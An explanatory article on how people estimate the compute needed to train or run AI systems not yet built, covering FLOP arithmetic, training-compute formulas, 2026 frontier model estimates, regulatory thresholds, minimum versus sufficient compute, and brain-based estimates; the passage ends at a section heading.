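# Estimating the compute needed for AI systems that have not yet been built

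## What a compute estimate measures

A compute estimate is a figure for how much computation it takes to create or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For an existing system, the figure comes from records of which chips its makers used and for how long, or from a count of the calculations its design requires. People have also made estimates for systems that nobody has built, especially machines with human mental abilities, and they began long before anyone could try to build one. An estimate for an unbuilt system always depends on a guess about its design, and different guesses have led to figures for the same ability that differ by many orders of magnitude.

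People usually make these rough estimates to forecast AI progress. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the question of how capable machines will be at a given date into how much compute there will be by then and what that compute will achieve. They consider the supply of compute easier to predict, because computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Someone who knows roughly how much compute a future system needs can then estimate when the trend will reach that amount. Spending decisions also depend on these estimates. Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know when AI might match people at various tasks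 before deciding what to fund. AI companies have to order chips and data centers well before they settle the design of the model that will use them. Lawmakers need estimates too. The European Union's AI Act singles out models above a fixed amount of training compute, and setting such a threshold requires a guess about how much compute the systems of the next few years will need.

### Operations and rates

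The common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers. Computers store these numbers as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures how fast a machine works. Multiplying this rate by the running time gives the amount of work. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years, to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. A hundred thousand such chips, all fully busy, would take about four months.

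The small raised number is the number of zeros, so 10¹⁵ is a one followed by fifteen zeros. Adding one to the raised number multiplies the value by ten, which is one order of magnitude. Estimates in this field are usually accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, so the difference between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ seldom matters, but the difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ does.

Counting operations requires conventions. The most common step in AI arithmetic is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, counts this step as two FLOP. It doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips generally do 16-bit operations faster.

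### Running a system and training it

Most modern AI systems are neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture, meaning its components, how they connect and how the system learns, rather than programming it line by line. The architecture contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training consists of feeding the network data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. After training, the network runs with its parameters fixed.

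Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a system. Running compute, also called inference compute, is what the finished system uses to do its task. It is a rate if the system works continuously and an amount if the task is a single item. The two can differ enormously. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, so training it took as much compute as classifying about a billion images.

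Training a system takes far more compute than running it once, because training involves running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played 4.9 million games against itself while it learned. A computer that could easily run some future AI might therefore be far too small to create it. An estimate of running compute leaves out the resources needed to obtain the software. Training compute is at least part of those resources, since training, as Carlsmith notes, turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand.

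### Counting the operations in training

For language models, a short formula gives the training compute from the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which text is split.

The formula works because matrix multiplication dominates AI computing, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*, and the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) is largely a sequence of such multiplications. A matrix here is a table of parameters. When a token passes through the network, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the network adds the product to a running total. This takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per parameter per token.

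In training, the computer then compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers to find out how each parameter should change. Every parameter takes part in two more multiply-and-add steps on the way back. One carries the error signal to the layer before, and the other finds how the error would respond to a change in that particular parameter. These cost 4 FLOP, which brings the total to 6:

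training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters on 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running it requires only the forward pass, about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a copy generating 50 tokens a second uses about 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The formula is an approximation that ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It also covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. In that stage the model produces attempts, and training rewards the better ones. The operations used to produce all the attempts have to be added separately, including those for attempts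 that the training procedure later discards.

The formula also needs adjusting for models that use only part of the network at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no work on that token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters rather than the total. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, needs 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 10 trillion tokens. That is a twentieth of what the formula would give with all trillion parameters, and half the compute of the 100-billion-parameter model above, even though the mixture-of-experts model is ten times as large.

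### Memory, bandwidth and communication

The sparse model reduces operations but not storage. The router may select any expert for the next token, so all trillion parameters must be kept in memory. At two bytes each, they take up 2 terabytes, more than any single AI chip holds. Memory is a separate requirement from operations, and so is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch stored data.

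Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model runs. The 100-billion-parameter model occupies 200 gigabytes. On a machine with a speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.0002 seconds. If the machine reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, fetching the parameters takes 0.05 seconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them, but the FLOP/s figure alone doesn't account for bandwidth. When a model is too big for one chip, the chips must also pass intermediate results to each other, and the speed of that communication is a third limit.

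For these reasons Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and inter-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. The choice of measure affects estimates of how fast capacity is growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Carlsmith sets the problem aside by assuming a computer with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and warns that the report's FLOP/s figures therefore can't be used to tell which actual machines would be enough. The report gives an example of arithmetic substituting for memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, running a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the connections between cells, so he had the computer regenerate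 the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This required extra arithmetic, so a FLOP count for that simulation partly reflects the memory shortage.

### The largest systems in 2026

Published figures for training compute normally cover the final training run and leave out the experiments before it. Including those experiments can change which of two models used more compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's yearly spending on research computing had risen from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

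Developers often keep even the final-run figure secret, so outsiders reconstruct it. Where they know the design and the data, they count operations, as above. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each A100 peaks at about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the whole cluster at full speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. Large runs fall well short of full speed. If this one achieved a third of it, the total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure commonly quoted for GPT-4. The share of peak speed is the least certain input, which is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. Its database gives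 every entry a 90% confidence range, which is a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models, 10 for the middle group and 31 for those it labels speculative.

Our World in Data reported that, at the start of December 2026, the highest estimate in the database was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to fifty times GPT-4, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The previous record was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, which estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the standard AI chip). If we assume that 100,000 chips ran for a hundred days, the estimate implies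 that each sustained about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is plausible, since current chips peak at a few times that rate in 16-bit arithmetic. The Nvidia V100, which Carlsmith used as a yardstick in 2020, reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000.

A leading model can take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were below that figure, some of them considerably, and that these included models that had advanced the state of the art (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very largest Claude models, which may well have used more. Still, leading companies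 appear to use amounts of training compute that differ by a factor of about ten.

That is awkward for laws based on training compute. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers because the higher threshold can miss capable models. A lower threshold covers many more models, and the number above any fixed threshold rises quickly anyway. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted one model, xAI's Grok-3, above 10²⁶ FLOP in its data in early 2025, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

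### The form of an estimate

Every figure so far, for built and unbuilt systems alike, has the form "with design D, task T needs about X." For example, with ResNet-152, classifying an image needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP. With a 100-billion-parameter transformer in which every parameter is active, writing 50 tokens a second needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s.

T has to include a standard and often a time limit. One of Carlsmith's sample tasks is to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it within an hour. A system allowed a week could do the same work with far fewer FLOP per second. X has to be labeled as an amount or a rate, and as compute for training or for running the system. D matters most, and people omit it most often. Without it, the statement about ResNet-152 becomes "classifying an image needs 10¹⁰ FLOP", which is a claim about every possible classifier and can't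 be supported by measuring one network.

The difficulty is greater for an unbuilt system, because nobody has observed design D performing task T. The estimator has to infer the link between them from other evidence, such as the workings of the brain or the performance of smaller models. Carlsmith concludes that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could probably match the brain at its tasks, but only with suitable software, which might be very difficult to write or train.

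## Enough, the minimum, and "equivalent to a brain"

People often shorten a compute estimate to "the task requires X", which is ambiguous. Suppose someone writes that matching a human programmer requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They may mean that some possible program could do the job on a computer of that speed (*sufficient compute*). They may mean, much more strongly, that no program could do it on a slower machine (*minimum compute*). They may mean that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a program that engineers could actually write or train (*findable compute*). Or they may mean that the programmer's brain itself does something like 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so that the figure is *equivalent* to the brain.

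Findable compute can't be lower than the minimum, because any program that engineers find is a possible program. It can be far higher, and it falls as people learn to build better programs, while the minimum doesn't depend on what people know.

### The bridge and the bricks

Carlsmith's figures for the brain are estimates of sufficient compute, not minimum compute. He explains the difference with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Your only evidence is an old bridge nearby. If it is also made of brick, you can count the bricks, and if there are 100,000, then 100,000 is enough. The minimum could be much lower, since you haven't worked out how efficient a bridge can be.

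The brain is the old bridge, and it may well be made of steel, since brain cells need not do anything that resembles floating-point arithmetic. You can still find a number of bricks that would be enough if you can work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel. But if someone asks how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, you can't answer until they explain what they want to know.

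Carlsmith adds mortar to the story to deal with arguments from energy. Every brick needs a pound of mortar, and you learn that the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If they built in brick, 100,000 bricks is enough, but this doesn't follow if they built in steel, which might need very little mortar for the strength it provides. Similarly, physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's 20 watts limit how many bits it can erase each second. This limits the FLOP/s needed to replace the brain only if a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and one FLOP is enough to do the work of such an operation. Carlsmith finds both premises plausible, but neither follows from the physics.

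### Four ideas of equivalence

Carlsmith sorts the things people might mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain into four concepts, and sees problems with all of them.

The simplest concept is the minimum FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. This is clear enough, but the minimum is hard to estimate from examples, for the reason the brick bridge illustrates.

Another is to require that the machine also work in a brain-like way, which means someone has to decide how brain-like it must be. Carlsmith cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of single molecules. Both models copy the brain, so requiring similarity doesn't determine one number without a reason for choosing one level of detail. If the required similarity is very loose, this concept becomes the same as the first.

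Equivalence could also mean the FLOP/s needed by a system that some realistic training process or engineering effort could produce. This definition is closer to what a planner wants to know, but the answer depends on which systems each method could find, and the brain provides little evidence about that.

The remaining concept supposes that a brain might have a rated speed, as a computer chip does. Carlsmith thinks that this either turns into one of the concepts based on task performance or brain-likeness, or raises questions of its own. The Nvidia V100 chip shows the difficulty of finding such a speed. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. We know the right figure because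 the designers decided which events in the chip count as an arithmetic operation, and nobody made that decision for the brain.

### Proving that X is the least possible

A single working system shows that a given amount of compute is enough, because anyone can measure how many operations it uses. Establishing a minimum requires ruling out every program that uses less, including programs nobody has thought of. Matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates AI computing, shows how large the gap between the two amounts can be.

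The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product, so n³ in total, or eight for two-by-two matrices. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that all eight were necessary, and found a way to do it with seven. To apply his method to larger matrices, you cut each matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as single numbers, and use the method again to multiply the blocks. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n^2.81.

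Others kept lowering the exponent for more than fifty years. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reports that refinements of one of Strassen's techniques brought it to 2.371339 and then to 2.371177. OpenAI's models, starting from a different idea about multiplying polynomials, got it below 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October.

Lower bounds improved much more slowly. Any method has to write down n² entries, so the exponent is at least 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that the best earlier results only showed that the number of multiplications must be at least a constant multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which leaves the lower bound on the exponent at 2. Many researchers believed the exponent was 2, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who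 were extremely confident of it. So at any date from 1969 until October 2026, an estimate of the minimum based on either the best known method or the experts' guess would have been wrong.

OpenAI published the matching lower bound on November 24, 2026, and it fixes the exponent at exactly 9/4. The proof supposes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and then, as Maier explains, uses that algorithm repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. The resulting network would be smaller than a separate proof shows is possible, so the supposed algorithm can't exist.

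Even specialists hadn't expected such a proof. Aaronson had thought that proving the exponent must be above 2 might be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), had been ready to treat 35 days without an improvement as a sign that 2.25 might be optimal, and had never considered that someone might prove it. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) had already shown something weaker, that no combination of the October proof's ingredients could yield an exponent below 9/4. A completely different method might still do better. A proof that transformers need at least X for some task would leave the same possibility open.

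The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as n becomes very large, but it doesn't determine how many are needed at any particular size. OpenAI's theorem does include a floor for every size, which is half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, the floor is about 3 million. Strassen's method uses 282 million multiplications, and the schoolbook method uses a little over a billion. So even though we know the exponent exactly, Strassen's method uses nearly a hundred times as many multiplications as the theorem's floor at a size that computers handle all the time.

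For three-by-three tables, the theorem shows only that at least 6 multiplications are needed, while the schoolbook method uses 27, so small cases need separate proofs. Wang (2026) used a computer search to prove that at least 20 are needed when the entries are just 0 or 1 and arithmetic wraps around so that 1 + 1 = 0. The search took an hour and a half on a laptop. The previous lower bound, 19, had stood since 2003.

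A minimum also depends on which steps the program may take. OpenAI's theorem covers programs that add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers. Gasarch points out that nobody has proved the same minimum for programs that work directly on bits. In *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, Zhou (2026) gives an example in which the minimum depends on whether a method may reuse intermediate results. The problem concerns groups of k points in a network that are all connected to one another, with q candidates for each place in the group. A method that can only add up separate products needs q^k of them. With reuse, the computation needed grows more slowly than q^(3k/4) when k is large.

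Nobody has a comparable lower bound for general intelligence. The matrix proof relies on exact definitions of the task and the permitted steps. There is no exact definition of "whatever a capable person can do", and no agreed limits on the designs that might do it. The only bound left is the equivalent of the n² argument, which is that a machine has to take in the question and output the answer.

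### A giant table and a hidden program

Minimum compute needs a careful definition. In principle, a machine could answer written questions of 100 characters by looking them up in a table that contains a good answer to every possible question. It would do almost no arithmetic, so if we count only FLOP/s, the minimum compute for answering questions well is close to zero.

The machine is impossible for a different reason, the size of its table. With 30 symbols to choose from, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible questions, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Someone would also have to work out every answer in advance, so the table saves compute at run time by moving an enormous amount of work into preparation. Carlsmith assumes ample memory but not an unrealistic amount, which rules out the giant table. Smaller trades of memory for arithmetic remain possible, so any stated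 minimum needs to specify a memory limit. Carlsmith accepts that these trades may complicate any talk of a minimum.

The other difficult case is a program that exists but that nobody could find. There are 2^8,000,000 possible programs one megabyte long, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Suppose that exactly one of them would match a human at every task while running on an ordinary laptop. A laptop would then be enough, and the minimum would be no higher. But if testing other programs gave no hint of where to look, a search could find the right one only by luck. Training couldn't find it either, because training needs each small adjustment to make the system a little better. Knowing that a laptop is enough therefore wouldn't help anyone decide how many chips to buy.

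Matrix multiplication has a mild version of this problem. OpenAI's October proof established that algorithms with an exponent of 9/4 exist, but it didn't explicitly construct them. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* supplied an explicit algorithm later the same month, but nothing guarantees that one will follow so quickly. Schoolbook multiplication was the best known method for centuries, although Strassen's 1969 method would have worked just as well then. A figure for findable compute therefore has to specify who is searching, with what resources, and for how long.

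### Could a mind run on less than a brain?

Nobody can calculate the minimum compute for a human-level mind, but people disagree about whether it is more or less than the brain uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that someone with enough knowledge could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one using fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to good use. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-level abilities. The text is an imaginary dialogue in which a character called Humbali raises objections.

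A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and most fire far less often. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that the brain can take no more than about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to perceive something. A chip can take around a billion steps in sequence every second, but the brain makes up for being slower by doing an enormous number of things at once.

The next premise is that serial and parallel computing aren't interchangeable. A machine that does 1,000 operations one after another can imitate a machine that does 1,000 at once by working through them in turn. The reverse often fails, because a later step may need the result of an earlier one. Doing a task in parallel can therefore take far more operations than doing it in sequence, but never far fewer. Yudkowsky's example is a spreadsheet program on a computer whose clock ticks 100 times a second. The program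 might need a billion processors, which would spend much of their time looking up stored results, but this wouldn't mean that spreadsheets inherently need a lot of computation.

This reasoning is sound, but it only shows that the sequential machine never needs more operations than the parallel one. It may not need fewer, since adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions whether they are done in sequence or in parallel. The sequential machine saves a lot only if thinking includes a good deal of work that takes more operations when done in parallel. AI chips also get their speed mainly from doing many operations at once. A V100 performs about 100,000 operations per clock cycle, so a program that had to run strictly one step at a time would waste nearly all of the chip's capacity.

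Yudkowsky then makes a similar point about precision, that a precise machine can imitate a noisy one much more easily than the reverse, which takes a lot of extra parts. For example, adding two 16-bit numbers exactly would take more synapses (the connections between neurons) than transistors. Evidence in Carlsmith's report supports this. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain often seems to use many of them to represent one quantity. One study found that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied in only about ten independent ways. A machine without the noise might not need all those copies. But Carlsmith also mentions that noisy, continuous hardware can do some operations with far fewer parts. An analog circuit, which represents numbers by the strength of a current, can multiply two 8-bit numbers with 4 to 8 transistors, where a digital circuit uses about 3,000. Some of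 what the brain does with little hardware could therefore take a lot of computation to reproduce digitally.

The final premise is that biology isn't very efficient, especially at complicated functions that evolved recently. Yudkowsky contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel for cells, which is more than 1.5 billion years old and uses energy with almost perfect efficiency. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each signal, and Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics permits. General intelligence evolved much later than neurons, so it would be strange if the brain's methods of thinking had reached even 1% of the best possible efficiency.

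This premise is the weakest guide to FLOP/s, because wasting energy is different from wasting operations. A computer can run an excellent algorithm on hardware that gets very hot. Digital chips waste energy on a similar scale, using 100,000 to a million times the physical minimum for each bit they erase, by Carlsmith's figures. jacob_cannell, a commenter on the dialogue, thinks the brain may already be near the physical limits for practical, conventional computers. The remaining argument, from age, is a good reason to expect waste because evolution had little time to refine general reasoning, but it doesn't tell us how much waste to expect.

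Humbali suggests that general intelligence might be impossible without simulating the brain down to its individual neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Yudkowsky grants that a copy of a particular person might need that much detail, but finds it very implausible that every chemical flow does something useful that no simpler design could replace. He takes more seriously the possibility that the slow changes that strengthen synapses involve more computation than people think, which would make the brain's useful compute higher than estimates based on signals alone. When Humbali asks how anyone can be so sure, Yudkowsky answers that experience teaches which kinds of surprise tend to happen, which may be true but won't persuade a reader who lacks that experience.

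Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised on Carlsmith's project, expected that for at least one task, the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain's resources. Carlsmith didn't investigate the idea, but pointed out that it would make facts about the brain much better evidence about the minimum compute needed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky can both be right, because they use different standards. Carlsmith's target is a speed at which a computer could do every task a brain can do, so the most demanding task determines the figure. If the brain is nearly optimal at even one task that occupies most of it, the minimum for the whole set can't be far below what the brain uses. Yudkowsky's machine only has to be as powerful as a human overall, so it could be worse than us at recognizing faces and much better at mathematics. Yudkowsky's argument from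 age makes vision and movement good candidates for Christiano's nearly optimal tasks, since evolution has been improving them for far longer than abstract reasoning.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about the minimum, engineers may not find such an efficient design soon. Yudkowsky agrees that the first AGI could use more or less hardware than a brain, and uses this uncertainty to argue against predicting dates from biology. The uncertainty also matters for treating the brain's compute as a safe upper limit. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, observed that the limit holds only if evolution didn't have access to algorithms that human researchers can't discover. If it did, engineers could have a computer as powerful as the brain, or much more powerful, and still not know how to make it think.

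## Running cost when the brain is the model

The human brain is the obvious system to study when estimating how much compute a human-level machine needs to run, because it already does everything a person can do. But a machine modeled on the brain could track groups of cells, single cells or single molecules, and this choice changes the estimate far more than any uncertainty about the brain's size.

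Carlsmith describes four methods for estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. In the mechanistic method, you count the events in the brain that seem to matter and estimate how many operations it takes to model each one. In the functional method, you find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computer's FLOP/s to the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to find an upper limit, and the communication method starts from the amount of communication between brain cells.

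### Counting signals at synapses

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, the cells that carry its fast signals. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse called a spike down a long fiber, which branches and meets other neurons at the synapses. There the spike releases chemicals that bring the receiving neuron closer to firing or hold it back. The size of this effect is the strength, or weight, of the synapse. The mechanistic estimate multiplies three numbers:

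FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

A neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses on average, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. Most neurons fire far below their maximum rate, partly because spikes use so much energy. Peter Lennie worked out in 2003 how much energy each spike uses, and estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Even when he chose every input to lower the energy per spike, he got only 0.94. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, but researchers are more likely to find a cell if it is firing. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reaching synapses every second.

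The simplest model of what happens next is that the neuron adds the synapse's weight to a running total. That is one FLOP, and it needn't be a precise one. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough for about 26 different strengths, so 8-bit arithmetic would probably do. In a real neuron the effect of a spike rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds as channels in the cell membrane open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP to reproduce this. Carlsmith allows up to 100, to leave room for things nobody has thought of. The two ends of the range are then:

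- 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Of the four orders of magnitude between these figures, the synapse count contributes one, the firing rate one, and the operations per spike two. The operations per spike are also the hardest to estimate more precisely. Better microscopes and electrodes can narrow the ranges for the first two factors, but the third depends on which features of a synapse matter for thinking, which a more careful synapse count won't show.

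The neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or not. Modeling this with an artificial neuron of the kind used in AI, updated every 10 milliseconds, would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A more lifelike model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which uses classic equations for the flow of charged atoms through the cell membrane, takes 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning adds perhaps another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith says these ranges aren't fully independent confirmation of each other, because he started from one FLOP per spike and asked what a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover.

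The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. The choice of how to program the simulation can therefore raise the estimate a thousandfold or more.

### Why so many estimates agree

Carlsmith lists nine published estimates of this kind, from 1989 to 2017, that range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections and one spike per second, and got 10¹⁵. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second, and got 2 × 10¹⁶. The estimates differ in their synapse counts and firing rates, but all nine assume that a spike at a synapse is the right thing to count. Having nine of them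 is therefore less reassuring than it might seem, because an error in that assumption would make them all wrong.

Later writers reuse this range. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from earlier reviews and adopts 10¹⁶ as a central value, so the figure is not new evidence about the brain. Sharma uses it to calculate that the world's entire energy supply could power about two billion "brain-equivalents" on current AI hardware, and calls the unit a rough yardstick, good to within a factor of ten.

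The communication method has the same problem. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimated that the links between neurons carry a total of 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals per second. Some supercomputers have been rated on a similar measure, how fast they can follow links in a large network, and the ones AI Impacts looked at had about 600 FLOP/s of capacity for every link they could follow per second. Applying this ratio to the brain gives roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the range for signals is exactly the product of AI Impacts' estimates for the number of synapses (1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴) and the average firing rate (0.1 to 2 per second). The method therefore repeats the synapse count, but replaces the operations per spike with a number taken from the design of supercomputers. Carlsmith hadn't checked these estimates and gave them little weight.

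The computer scientist Ralph Merkle's calculation is more independent because it starts from energy. Sandberg (2016) explains in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* that a spike travels down an insulated fiber by jumping between gaps in the insulation, and each jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Ten watts would power 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second, which Merkle took to be about the number of synaptic operations per second. This is close to the top of Carlsmith's range for spikes reaching synapses. It supports the first two factors in the formula but not the third.

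### From groups of neurons to single molecules

Emulating a whole brain is a more demanding goal than building a machine that can do the brain's tasks. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces a system's behavior by reproducing its internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their counterexample is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up an answer.

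The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" has enormous consequences for cost. The estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned earlier, which date from 2008, cover a series of levels between the two extremes. These are some of their figures for emulating a human brain in real time, as Carlsmith reports them:

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
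| Single neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome (small molecules involved in the cells' chemistry) | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

This is a good way to present an estimate for an unbuilt system. Each row gives the cost if a certain level of detail were enough, and there is no need to average the rows, which would be meaningless. The figures are still rough. Carlsmith notes that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't seem to follow the method used for the others, which would give about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. "Molecular" can also mean very different things. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, more than 13 orders of magnitude below the last row.

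Most participants in a 2007 workshop on emulation expected the right row to lie between spiking neurons and the metabolome, so between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, though they were a self-selected group. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved. They think only experiments can answer it, and recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, whose nervous systems are small enough to measure thoroughly.

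### When arithmetic isn't the bottleneck

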